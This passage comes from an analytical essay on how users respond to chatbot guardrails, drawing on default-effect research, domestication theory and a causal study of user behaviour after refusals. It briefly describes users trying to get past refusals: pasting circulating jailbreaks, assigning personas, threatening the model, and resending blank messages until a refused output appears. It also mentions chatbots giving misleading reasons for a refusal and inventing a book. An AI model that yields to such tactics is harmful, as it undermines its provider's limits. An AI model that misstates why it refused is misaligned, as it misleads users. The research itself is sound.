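But users can also argue with a chatbot, which they couldn't do with the seal on a disk drive. A novelist may get her scene by explaining that it is fiction. The chatbot's explanation for a refusal can also mislead her, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. It may cite a policy when the real obstacle was an instruction from the app's maker, which would lead her to adjust to a rule that doesn't exist.

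Woolgar's evidence comes from one company, and secrecy about the new product meant that nearly all the trial subjects, including Woolgar, already worked there. The study shows in detail how a firm tries to decide in advance how its customers will behave. But as Silverstone and Haddon objected, it doesn't show whether the firm succeeds once the machine is in someone's home. Woolgar also gives a commercial reason for leaving users some freedom. The company wanted to sell one machine to primary schools, universities, businesses and government offices, and he thought a machine built around too narrow an idea of the user would not sell. Providers of general chatbots have the same problem, which limits how strictly they can configure their users.

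### Why people keep defaults

Users can override a default constraint, unlike a refusal or a filter, but it still works because many people never do. Psychologists and economists have measured this tendency to stick with defaults by comparing opt-in choices, in which people must act to get something, with opt-out choices, in which they must act to avoid it. The usual example is organ donation. The donor rate is in the high nineties in countries where citizens count as donors unless they tick a box, and far lower where they must tick a box to join.

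Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. The 0.68 effect is large for this kind of research. A comparable analysis of nudges towards healthy eating, such as smaller plates, found an effect of 0.23.

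With an average default effect of 27 points, whether most people keep a default depends on how many would have chosen it themselves. Suppose that 30 percent of illustrators would switch on a limit on gore if an image tool came with it off. If the tool came with the limit on, about 57 percent would keep it and 43 percent would remove it. If only 10 percent would have switched it on themselves, most illustrators would remove it.

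Jachimowicz and colleagues consider three explanations for the default effect. The first is endorsement, in which people take the default as a recommendation from someone who knows better. A new user may assume that the provider chose a cheerful tone because it suits most fiction. The second is ease, since keeping the default takes no effort. The third is endowment, in which people treat the default as something they already have and judge any alternative as a possible loss. An illustrator used to a glossy finish may first notice what a rougher setting removes.

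Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of these mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested endorsement or endowment, but ease made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about the result for ease, because the experiments seldom varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this difficulty. Chile, for example, at one point replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. The difficulty varies even more in creative tools, where changing a tone setting may take a few seconds, while retraining a downloadable model takes skill and suitable hardware.

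People also keep defaults because they don't know they can change them. A form with a visible tick box largely removes this reason, but a user of a creative tool may never learn that a setting exists. The experiments may therefore understate how many people leave hidden or badly signposted settings alone.

Other findings suggest that working writers will keep fewer defaults than the average person. Results varied widely between studies. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases, and Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people have weaker preferences there. A novelist has strong preferences about how she portrays a murderer. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A writer who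 thinks her AI provider is squeamish might react the same way.

Decision time also affects how much people rely on defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) pooled the results of four experiments and four pilots. One of the experiments was preregistered and used a nationally representative sample. The paper found that short decision times increased the default's advantage, which was trivial or absent when people took longer. Someone making a birthday card will probably accept the image tool's house style, while an illustrator who spends a week on a book cover has time to look for the setting.

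None of the experiments that Jachimowicz and colleagues analysed involved a generative tool, since their search for studies ended in May 2017. To estimate the effect for guardrails, a researcher would need to know how many subscribers have ever written a custom instruction, switched models or changed a content setting, and how many did so because of a limit they disliked. Even a very low figure could mislead, because a small group of habitual users produces most of the fiction chats. If 95 percent of users left a setting untouched, most of the fiction could still come from people who had changed it.

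### Coursework and companionship

Studies of people who have already domesticated a chatbot show how much of their time they spend contesting its limits. Ammari and colleagues first analysed a set of undergraduates' ChatGPT logs in 2025. The logs are useful here because they record what students typed rather than what they remembered typing. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same logs. The researchers coded 1,882 of the 10,536 messages by hand, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply their categories to the full set, and derived five genres of use, meaning recurring ways of treating the chatbot.

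| Genre | What the students did | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Workhorse | Looked things up, pasted in homework questions, asked for short pieces of text | By far the most common; 1,391 messages contained a stock phrase from multiple-choice homework |
| Anthropomorphic sensemaking | Treated ChatGPT as a companion, with courtesy and jokes | 154 messages contained "please" |
| Algorithmic auditing and repair | Corrected mistakes, rephrased, insisted on another answer | 80 messages contained "wrong" |
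| Metacognitive processing | Tested their own understanding against the chatbot's | In-depth use by 10 of the 36 students |
| Trust calibration | Questioned answers, checked them elsewhere, gave up on unreliable ones | 7 of the 36 students |

Any contest over guardrails should appear in the genre that Ammari and colleagues' 2025 paper called "repair and negotiation". It covered vague answers, factual errors, refusals and technical limits, as when ChatGPT lost track of something a student had explained earlier or stopped halfway through a piece of code. Students rephrased the question, added context or typed "continue". Some pressured the chatbot, and one told it, "i said its A, so say that". Nearly all of these were attempts to get a correct or complete answer to a question that ChatGPT was willing to address, and students seldom contested what the tool would permit.

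Students tried to get past the model's limits in only two of the 1,631 logged conversations. In both, the student pasted in a jailbreak prompt already in circulation and then made a request that ChatGPT would normally decline, and ChatGPT still declined. Ammari and colleagues add that no student asked which version of the model they were using or whether it stored what they typed. The students checked ChatGPT's answers but showed little curiosity about the system itself.

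Dissatisfied students often just left. One was looking for recent young-adult fiction, and ChatGPT invented a novel, with a synopsis and a publication date. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT could suggest only bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and then left. Students were less likely to return after messages in which ChatGPT stated a limitation, a category that included policy refusals as well as its inability to browse the web. The later analysis gives more weight to leaving than the 2025 paper did, which had presented repair as an alternative to abandoning the tool, but neither repairing nor leaving changes a guardrail.

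These figures fit the prediction that most people will work within limits, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A student who asks what a multiplexer is will rarely run into a guardrail, and so has no limit to contest. The relevant figure would be the share of refusals that led to a workaround, not the share of all conversations. The students also volunteered their complete chat histories, which those who had tried jailbreaking may have been less willing to do. The logs also come from early versions of ChatGPT.

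Replika, a chatbot used mainly as a friend or partner, is a case where users do care about the limits. For *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) interviewed 20 women about it in late 2023. The women, aged 22 to 61, came from online communities of Replika users, and all opened the app at least once a day.

Their accounts are full of chores and daily routines. Leslie talked to her Replika in the morning and again after work, and on Thursdays she called it for encouragement while grocery shopping. When Julie could not find paneer in a shop, the chatbot suggested tofu. When Melissa said she planned to mop the floor, hers proposed a "mopping party". Others logged in daily to collect virtual coins, a reward the company had designed to bring them back. Angela often lost her streak because the app did not register a visit until she closed the chat window, but this did not worry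 her much.

The same women also disputed what the company had done to the chatbot. Replika had a stock line saying it was an AI without feelings, which Depounti and Natale describe as a disclaimer meant to prevent deception. Several women took it as evidence that Replika did have feelings. Cynthia thought that Replikas had feelings and that their programming oppressed them, and she said hers had suffered when the company introduced filters in February 2023. Shanae believed that hers once had emotions and had lost them to censorship. The company's website recommended Replika as a friend and not as an assistant, but two other women used it as one. Jasmine had made hers an "ultimate assistant butler" for her diet, and Hannah brought hers news articles to help her understand them.

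The women reinterpreted the limits and found uses that the designers had discouraged, but they kept logging in and described no change to the limits themselves. However, Depounti and Natale recruited keen, regular users, so they probably missed anyone who had left in anger over the filters. That makes adapting to the limits look more common than it was.

The two studies show that a chatbot can become part of daily life with little open conflict over its limits, but neither is about creative tools. Some students asked for help with prose, and one Replika user made up songs and stories to pass the time in hospital. Neither case resembles that of a novelist who needs a particular scene, because the blocked scene may be her whole reason for opening the chatbot. The studies don't establish whether there would be as little conflict when the limits apply to the creative work itself.

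### When the user is the one who changes

The Trondheim researchers define domestication as a two-way process, which allows for the user doing most of the adapting. Those who think users will mostly work within guardrails expect this, because a writer can change her habits within a week, far sooner than she could change a hosted model.

Ammari and colleagues borrow a phrase from the sociologist Deborah Lupton's work on data and describe students as "remaking the AI and being remade by it". Their logs support the claim that students were remade much better than the claim that they remade the AI. The students learned lasting habits, such as adding constraints to a question and cutting a failed broad request down to a single error message or variable. Their effects on ChatGPT mostly ended with the conversation, and the next student used the same model, unless OpenAI drew on their chats for later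 training. Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life*, a summary of the Replika research, also describes AI as influencing its users, saying it is "quietly reshaping daily routines".

The novelist might adapt gradually, over several books. She finds that the chatbot handles grief better than violence, so in her second book the deaths happen off the page. By the fourth, reviewers are praising her restraint, and she has come to agree with them. She has not felt blocked by the guardrail for years. A domestication researcher could fairly describe her chatbot as thoroughly domesticated, even though its guardrail has not changed.

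Those who expect reshaping can reply that users who seem to accept a guardrail may still be interpreting it in their own way. *Reconfiguring the user* makes a related argument about software development, that researchers have to study how users decode a technology as well as what its producers put into it. The Replika interviews illustrate this. Usage records would show a woman who opens the app every morning and chats about her day, and only an interview would reveal that she considers her companion a victim of censorship. If domestication consists partly in giving a technology a meaning, then she has reshaped this guardrail by treating as oppression what the company meant as honesty.

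That changes what the limit means to her, but the disclaimer still appears for her and everyone else. She has accepted the guardrail while disagreeing with it, under the definitions that separate alteration from the other responses. Her disagreement still matters for any forecast, because a user who regards a limit as censorship seems more likely to leave, complain or try a borrowed workaround than one who regards it as part of the chatbot's character, even if the two behave identically for a year.

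Researchers cannot tell these users apart from chat logs alone. If a session stops after a softened scene, the novelist may have been satisfied, given up, or written the murder herself in her word processor. Researchers would need to know what she wanted before she opened the tool. They could ask writers to describe a scene in advance, then compare that description with the request they type, the text they receive and the page they keep. If the finished page matches the original plan, the guardrail has taken some of her time but hasn't changed the book. If it matches the chatbot's version, an interview could establish whether she changed her mind or settled for what she could get.

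A change in the guardrail would provide a harder test. When a provider relaxes its limits on violence in fiction, researchers could follow writers who have used the tool for two years. If their requests soon become darker, they had been holding back and never really accepted the limit. If their requests stay mild, while new subscribers with similar tastes in crime fiction ask for murders from the first day, the long-standing users have changed. The provider would have to announce the new rule clearly, because writers who stopped asking for murders two years ago would not otherwise find out that they are now allowed.

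## The case that the theory makes no such prediction

Either result of that study would fit domestication theory. A domestication researcher could say that writers whose requests turned darker had kept their own standards all along, and that writers whose requests stayed mild had adapted to the tool. Both readings are reasonable, but the researcher could choose between them only after seeing the result. On the third view, the theory always works this way and makes no prediction about guardrails, so it supports neither the expectation that users will reshape them nor the expectation that users will adjust to them.

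### A place for every outcome

The theory's founders accepted from the start that domestication could fail. Silverstone and Haddon write that it involves consumers in taking technologies home and in "making, or not making, them acceptable and familiar". *Applying Domestication*, a study of how the internet became part of the home, likewise presents the concept as a way to "describe and analyse" acceptance, rejection and use.

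Some of the best cases in this research concern people who did not adopt a technology. Haddon's 2006 review mentions households, mainly middle-class ones, that resisted satellite dishes because outsiders might think they watched television all day. It also describes people aged 60 to 75 in 1990s Britain who felt that some technologies were not for their generation, and poor single parents who never considered buying a computer.

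Researchers have since added terms for what can happen after domestication. Norwegian researchers speak of de-domestication when a technology loses its place in someone's life. *Conceptualizing re-domestication* (Peil and Röser, 2023) examines how people renegotiate the place of a medium they have already domesticated, perhaps after a new product comes out, a baby arrives or a couple divorces. Peil and Röser call domestication "volatile, messy and often unpredictable". *You Can’t Smell Roses Online* (Karlsen and Syvertsen, 2020) uses the term "reverse domestication" in discussing self-help guides for people who want less media in their lives.

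All five responses to a guardrail therefore fit the theory. If the novelist keeps the remorseful nurse, she has fitted the chatbot into her routine. If she moves the deaths off the page, she has adapted to it, and if she finds a wording that gets her the original scene, she has made it her own. If she changes a setting, she has completed the design, and if she cancels her subscription, domestication has failed.

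The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory has empirical content only to the extent that it rules something out. Suppose one forecaster expects seven in ten novelists to reword a request after a refusal, while another expects some to reword it, some to change the scene and some to leave. If only two in ten reword it, the first forecaster was wrong. The second could not have been wrong whatever happened, so that forecast doesn't help the provider plan.

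Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. Statisticians measure how far a finding supports one hypothesis over another by dividing the probability of the finding under the first by its probability under the second. Domestication theory gives no probability for any of the five responses, so this ratio can't be calculated.

Domestication theory is a vocabulary, and a vocabulary doesn't have to predict what people will do. English grammar covers every sentence the novelist might write, but nobody expects it to predict her next one. The lack of predictions becomes a problem only when someone cites the theory as grounds for a forecast.

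### Explaining cases after the fact

The methods of domestication research suit interpretation better than forecasting. Haddon recounts in the 2016 review that the earliest British researchers combined observation and interviews with time-use diaries, mental maps of the home, family albums and household budgets. This took so much time and money that later British studies relied more on interviews. In the 2011 article, Haddon compares the analysis to detective work, because the researcher has to piece together what people say with what their finances, schedules and families are like. Both kinds of work explain what has already happened, and doing that well doesn't mean being able to predict what will happen next.

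Much of the evidence is also retrospective. Peil and Röser draw on a project in which 25 couples in Germany were interviewed several times between 2008 and 2016. In the first interview, researchers also asked the couples to recall getting the internet. This extended the period covered to 20 years, but the account of the early years relies on memory. Haddon warns that interviewees sometimes want to justify their decisions, and that some later change their story a little.

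Haddon wrote in a 2006 review that domestication analysis "tends not to try to prove the existence of social trends" and that studies dedicated to trends do that better. A prediction that most writers will reshape guardrails, or that most will work within them, is a claim about a social trend.

The concept also changed over time. In *Domesticating domestication*, Silverstone (2006) looked back on about fifteen years of research and observed that concepts "take on a life of their own". According to Peil and Röser, the same chapter recast appropriation as commodification. Haddon's 2007 tribute mentions other revisions, such as whether to treat imagining a technology before buying it as a separate process. Haddon's 2011 article even swaps the usual meanings of objectification and incorporation, using objectification for time and incorporation for space. This is probably a slip, and nothing in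 the article depends on it. If researchers derived forecasts from those terms, swapping them would have changed the forecasts.

In 1996 Silverstone and Haddon set out to construct something firmer, "a middle range theory of innovation", a phrase they connect with work by the organisational researchers Wanda Orlikowski and Daniel Robey. The American sociologist Robert Merton, who made the idea of middle-range theory famous, meant a theory broader than the working hypotheses of everyday research but narrower than a general account of society. He expected researchers to derive specific hypotheses from such a theory and test them. By his standard, a middle-range theory of domestication should yield some statement about guardrails that could turn out false.

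Another American sociologist, Herbert Blumer, described a more modest kind of concept, the "sensitizing concept", which "merely suggests directions along which to look" (quoted in Bakardjieva's *New Paradigm or Sensitizing Concept*, 2020). Bakardjieva recommends this role for the notion of practice in media studies, but it also describes most domestication research well. Haddon similarly writes that the names of the four processes can "sensitize researchers" to questions about consumption. A researcher who knows them will ask the novelist when she opens the chatbot, who else has a say in how she uses it and what she tells her editor. But the names don't indicate whether she will reword a refused request.

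AURA Lab's *Domestication (Domestication Theory)*, a university teaching page, reports the criticism that the framework "describes rich cases better than it predicts outcomes". The criticism is fair, judging by Haddon's reviews. Silverstone and Haddon aimed for a middle-range theory, but most later research has used domestication as a sensitizing concept.

### Do researchers overrate resistance?

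A separate objection is that domestication research leans towards finding defiant users. Bakardjieva places it in a line of work that shifted from asking what media do to people to asking what people do with media. British cultural studies researchers showed that viewers could accept, negotiate or resist a programme's message. Domestication researchers went further and asked what people do to the media themselves. Bakardjieva writes that studies of media in everyday life chose to highlight users' agency, in opposition to theories in which economics or technology decides everything. Silverstone criticised the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu for paying too little attention to the "squirming and the resistances" of consumers.

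Meaghan Morris, an Australian cultural critic, attacked the wider tendency to celebrate pleasure and resistance in popular culture in her essay "Banality in Cultural Studies" (1988). She had read so many articles of this kind that she imagined a publisher running them all off from one master disk. She also thought that critics such as John Fiske, who wrote about television audiences, portrayed "the people" as inventive and ironic readers, in a flattering image of the critics themselves. Her essay appeared four years before the founding chapter on domestication, so it applies to the theory only as far as domestication researchers share this tendency.

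Some of the evidence that users reshape guardrails, including Heuser and Vulpius's study of playful Reddit forums, is open to this objection. If researchers choose lively cases and then treat them as typical, a forecast based on their work will partly reflect their own interests.

Defenders can reply that domestication researchers have written a good deal about constraint. Silverstone and Haddon hold that economic, political and cultural institutions both constrain and enable what consumers can do, and that consumers mostly cannot see these constraints. Established household patterns constrain them too. Haddon notes that some of the earliest studies found less change than enthusiasts for new technology had hoped, because people had little spare time and many obligations. Silverstone argued in a 2005 collection on everyday life in Europe that a certain scepticism tends to be built into the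 approach. Haddon's example is Maren Hartmann's research on young adults, who supposedly belonged to a "net generation" but were often hesitant about new technology.

The reply answers Morris fairly well. Research with so many accounts of tired parents, rejected gadgets and slow habits is hardly a celebration of resistance, although AURA Lab still reports a complaint that the framework makes negotiation inside the home look "freer than it is" by underplaying power, gender and money. The reply also makes forecasting harder. If institutions constrain users and users are inventive, a forecaster needs to know whether the constraints or the inventiveness will matter more in a given case, and the theory provides no way to weigh them.

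### Two theories that do predict

The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out a theory with more definite consequences in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). He proposed that when people believe they are free to do something and then find that freedom threatened or removed, they become motivated to restore it. This motivation, which he called reactance, makes the forbidden option more attractive. It is stronger the surer people were of the freedom, the more it matters to them and the more severe the threat. In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues had students rate several records and promised them a free choice of one. When the experimenters then said that one record had not arrived, students tended to find it more attractive.

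If the novelist had assumed she could have the poisoning scene, a refusal should make her want it more. She may reword the request, complain to the provider or take the scene to another tool, since any of these could restore her freedom. Brehm's theory doesn't say which she will choose, but it does rule out her calmly losing interest. Researchers could test this by asking writers to rate how much they want a scene, then having a chatbot write it for half of them and refuse the other half. If the refused writers did not come to want it more than the others did, that would count against the theory.

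Camille Wortman and Brehm argued in 1975 that people who expect to have control react against losing it at first, but become passive if repeated efforts fail. A novelist might therefore fight the first few refusals and give up by the twentieth. Researchers who studied only her first week with the tool would mistake her early resistance for the whole pattern.

Fred Davis, an American information systems researcher, developed the technology acceptance model and published its best-known test in 1989. The model explains people's use of a system by their beliefs that it will help them do their work (perceived usefulness) and that using it will take little effort (perceived ease of use). Davis tested measures of both beliefs in two studies, with a total of 152 users and four computer programs. In one study, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with people's reported use of a program, and ease of use at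 0.45. In the other, the correlations with people's predictions of their own future use were 0.85 and 0.59.

A refusal makes a chatbot less useful to the novelist, and having to reword requests makes it harder to use, so the model predicts that she will use it less in both cases. Because usefulness correlated more strongly with use than ease of use did, a block she cannot get past should reduce her use more than one she can get past in ten minutes. The model predicts little besides use. "Acceptance" in Davis's sense means willingness to use a system, so a writer who gets round the guardrail every day counts as an accepting user, as does one who has never noticed it.

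| Situation | Reactance theory | Technology acceptance model |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses a scene the novelist cares about and expected to get | She wants the scene more and tries to get it | She thinks the tool less useful and uses it less |
| She gets the scene after several rewordings | With her freedom restored, the urge fades | The tool is still useful but harder to use, so her use falls slightly |
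| The refusal orders her to drop the subject | She reacts more strongly than to a polite refusal | It makes no difference, if she can do as much with the tool as before |
| The chatbot keeps refusing for months | She may stop trying | She keeps it for the tasks it does well, or leaves |

Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović (2026), in *Framework domestication of AI tools in the everyday lives of Croatian citizens*, combine domestication theory with the acceptance model. They surveyed 500 people from an online panel about how often they used AI tools and what they thought of them. They classed the 54.5 percent who used the tools at least a few times a month as users. Users agreed more strongly than non-users that AI could help with daily tasks, averaging 4.12 against 2.95 on a five-point scale. Of the 118 people who never used AI, 57.1 percent said they didn't know enough about it, which was the most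 common reason. Mravunac and colleagues conclude that domestication often breaks down at the appropriation stage.

The survey found that people who think AI is useful use it more, as Davis's model predicts. But it collected answers at a single point in time, so it can't show whether a good opinion of the tools leads to use or the reverse. It also measured domestication by frequency of use, attitudes and patterns of everyday use, and none of its questions dealt with refusals or filters. A novelist who works around a guardrail every day and one who accepts it every day would both count as users. The five reasons it listed for not using AI did not include a refused request. Someone who had left over a guardrail might have ticked "I do not consider AI tools useful for my needs", as 23.8 percent did. The survey also counted people who used AI only several times a year as non-users, which would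 include a writer who opened a chatbot for one difficult chapter each season.

The article uses the acceptance model to link beliefs to use, and domestication theory to name the stages. This supports the third view, because the researcher needed another theory to get a testable expectation.

### What the theory does rule out

Defenders of domestication theory can answer that it does exclude some outcomes. If novelists, teachers and film-makers all used the same chatbot in the same way, exactly as its provider intended, and attached the same meaning to its limits, the theory would be wrong. Haddon writes that domestication researchers usually see change as evolutionary, since people tend to build new uses on what they already do. It would therefore also count against the theory if most novelists gave up their old working methods within a few months of getting a chatbot.

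The theory rules out uniform use, but that is a weak prediction. Hardly anybody expects everyone to use a chatbot in the same way, and a single user who differed would be enough to satisfy it. The theory's defenders have a stronger case with conditional expectations, which state what people will tend to do in particular circumstances. Haddon finds that detailed case studies usually reveal a limited range of common experiences, and some of these suggest forecasts.

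A British cable company, for example, wanted to know why so few managers and professionals subscribed. Silverstone and Haddon found that these people's free time on weekday evenings came in stretches too short to watch a film, while every package included films. This implies that a cheaper package without films should sell better to them. The industry later introduced such packages, but Haddon gives no sales figures and doesn't know whether the research had any influence.

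Peil and Röser's couples are another example. In 2008 most kept the internet in a separate room, although home Wi-Fi had been available since 2002 and some owned laptops. This worked while both partners went online only a few times a week. As they used the internet more, couples began to complain about losing time together, and by 2011 a slight majority had brought it into shared living spaces. The technology had allowed this for years, but the couples did it only when they had a reason to in their daily lives.

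Researchers can also check such patterns on a larger scale. After early interviews showed that people tried to control their phone calls, Haddon put questions about it into a survey of five European countries to see how general the practice was. Five expectations about guardrails could go through the same kind of check:

1. Writers will use more workarounds if they belong to a community that shares them. Haddon found that people often made limited use of a technology when they knew nobody who could help them with it. It would count against this expectation if writers who joined such a community responded to refusals just as they had before.
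2. More users will exit where a close rival is available. Haddon notes that people give up a technology more easily when a "functional alternative" does the same job. The evidence against would be a comparable tool with looser limits and a similar price, whose arrival did not make refused users leave any faster.
3. When a provider tightens a guardrail, writers who have built their routines around the tool will leave less often than newcomers who want the same scenes. Haddon describes how people become locked into technologies they have organised their lives around. If established users left at the same rate or faster, this expectation would fail.
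4. Writers will contest the limits that conflict with the standards of their own trade. Crime novelists should contest a block on violence more often than romance novelists do, and romance novelists should do the same with a block on sex. If both groups contested both blocks equally often, the idea of a moral economy would be no help in predicting their behaviour.
5. Writers will change a content setting when their work changes, as when they start a darker book. The expectation would fail if most changes came in the days after the provider announced the setting, whatever the writers were working on.

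None of the five gives a number, and none implies that guardrails will change, since that usually depends on the provider. A defender of the theory could also explain away a failed prediction by saying that the community was not close enough or the rival not similar enough. Researchers would have to define these terms before collecting data. For instance, they might count a rival as similar enough only if it writes the scene the original tool refused and costs no more.

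Some of these expectations would also follow from other theories. The acceptance model predicts that more users will leave when a rival is more useful, and Brehm's reactance theory predicts more resistance when a limit affects something important to the writer. The third expectation is a better test because reactance theory suggests the opposite. Established users would lose a freedom they had enjoyed for years and newcomers never had, which implies that they should react more strongly. If they also left faster than newcomers, reactance would explain the result better than domestication. If they complained more but stayed, either theory could still be right, and researchers would have to look at what the writers did next.

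## What users do after a refusal

People who expect users to reshape guardrails and those who expect users to work within them disagree first about how often users push back when a model refuses a request. The undergraduates' ChatGPT logs can't settle this, because coursework seldom runs into a guardrail. A useful study has to start with a set of refusals and count how many times the user pushed back.

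Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses logs of real chatbot conversations to study what users do after a refusal. Models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the reply, so simply comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading. With Koala, an early open chatbot, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev controlled for what they had asked.

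### Chance as an experiment

A language model writes its reply one word at a time, calculating how likely each possible next word is and picking one partly at random. The same model can therefore refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. Kireyev treats this as an accidental experiment. If two people send the same request and chance alone decides which of them gets an answer, then any average difference in what such people do next comes from the refusal.

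In the logs of a November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, for example, the same fan fiction request appears word for word in ten conversations. The request was for a synopsis of an invented episode, based on the film *Encanto*, in which the heroine hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and wrote the synopsis once.

Exact repeats like this are too few to support a whole study, so Kireyev also uses requests that nearly match:

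1. The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M records a demonstration site where people tried out different models in 2023, and WildChat records a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models.
2. An AI judge decides whether the model's first reply is a refusal. This is the treatment.
3. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message of any kind, even a blank one.
4. Kireyev keeps only conversations whose opening request scores above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how risky a text looks. Harmless requests score close to zero, and refusals are concentrated above that line.
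5. Software turns each request into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. Kireyev can then compare refused requests with answered ones that are close to them in both meaning and risk.

The quantity to estimate is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here Y(1) is 1 if the user continues after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. The condition T = 1 limits the average to conversations in which the model did refuse. Nobody can observe what those users would have done after an answer, so Kireyev predicts it from other conversations. Let m be the predicted chance that a user with a given request continues after an answer, e the predicted chance that the model refuses that request, and n the number of refused conversations. Then

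τ ≈ (1/n) × [ Σ(refused) (Y − m) − Σ(answered) (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m) ]

The first sum compares what refused users did with the prediction. The second corrects the prediction using users who got answers, and gives most weight to requests that the model was likely to refuse. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, m was 0.293 and the user stopped, which adds −0.293 to the first sum. For the user who received the synopsis, m was 0.371, but that user stopped too. That prediction was too high, so the second sum moves the estimate back towards zero.

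All this assumes that nothing outside the request's meaning and risk score influences both the refusal and the user's next step. That is a safe assumption for exact duplicates, but it could fail for near matches, for instance if a phrase typical of jailbreak attempts makes the model refuse and is also more common among persistent users. Kireyev calculated that such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn any of six of the 13 main estimates, while a weaker one could overturn the other seven.

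### Thirteen estimates

The full collection has 354,127 conversations with 15 models. Four models appear in two samples, making 19 model-sample combinations, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In those 13, users sent 198,004 requests above the risk line, and the models refused 22,242, about 11 percent.

| Model and sample | Refused conversations | Change in continuation, in percentage points | 95% interval |
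|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 5,943 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 600 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | 2,311 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 537 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
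| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | 766 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | 978 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | 2,994 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, base model (LMSYS) | 1,226 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

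In seven cases a refusal clearly made users less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 points. In the other six the interval includes zero, but this doesn't rule out an effect. The intervals for Koala and for GPT-4o mini's risky sample lie mostly below zero. With GPT-4.1 mini, Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2 percent of these users would have continued even after an answer, so a refusal could barely lower that share. The clearest null result is for the Llama base model, which wasn't trained to act as a chatbot or to refuse requests.

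GPT-4o appears in the table twice. Its figure fell 7.6 points after a refusal in WildChat's general traffic, but only 2.9 points in the sample chosen for risky requests. Both entries are for the same version of the model on the same site, so users' reactions depend partly on who is asking and what they want. The table's figures may therefore not hold for novelists.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model whose users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to a group of very persistent people. When they continued, 41 percent of their next messages were blank, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. Of the messages with words, 78 percent repeated or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev compared only requests from different users, the increase fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

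### Out of a hundred refused conversations

A user who continues after a refusal may be pushing back, changing the subject or saying thank you. Kireyev had an AI judge sort all 3,046 messages that followed a refusal in the 13 samples, along with 2,000 that followed an answer. Of the messages after a refusal, 395 were blank. The judge classified 58 percent of the rest as retrying or rephrasing the request, and another 20 percent as escalating, for example by giving the model a persona to play or by threatening it.

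These percentages describe only the people who sent another message after a refusal, so they don't show that most users resist. Of the 22,242 refused conversations, 3,046 (13.7 percent) continued, and about 86 percent stopped at the refusal.

| What the user did next | Share of worded messages after a refusal | Share of worded messages after an answer | Per 100 refused conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
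| Retried, rephrased or refined the request | 58.3% | 82.8% | 6.9 |
| Escalated | 19.5% | 6.5% | 2.3 |
| Changed the subject | 9.8% | 7.8% | 1.2 |
| Complained without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Thanked the model, chatted or did something else | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Sent a blank message | – | – | 1.8 |
| Sent nothing | – | – | 86.3 |

Users wrote messages pressing for the refused request in about nine conversations out of 100, or in 11 if all the blank messages count as attempts to get another reply. They clearly escalated in about two out of 100.

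The column for answers shows that people who continue a conversation usually stay with their request even after the model has answered it, because they want a second verse or a shorter version. Escalation and complaints are therefore better signs of resistance than the 58 percent figure. Escalation was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were eight times as common. This fits reactance theory's prediction that people try to restore a lost freedom, though only for the minority who wrote back.

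The 86 percent also has to be compared with a baseline, because many chatbot conversations end after one exchange. Weighting Kireyev's 13 estimates by the number of refusals behind each gives an average loss of 5.6 percentage points. Adding this to the 13.7 percent who continued suggests that about 19 percent would have continued if the models had answered. The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is very uncertain, but setting it to zero raises the result only to about 20 percent.

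So in roughly 80 of the 100 conversations, the user would have sent nothing further even after an answer. On balance, the refusal stopped five or six more. The effect varied widely between models. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that 14 percent of users continued after a refusal and that about 28 percent of the same users would have continued after an answer, so the refusal halved continuation. Among all the requests this model answered, 36 to 41 percent of users continued, depending on the month.

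A user who stops after an answer probably has what she came for, whereas one who stops after a refusal may have accepted the limit or gone elsewhere. So although the figures support the view that most users don't contest a refusal on the spot, they don't show that most users accept it.

### What the logs miss

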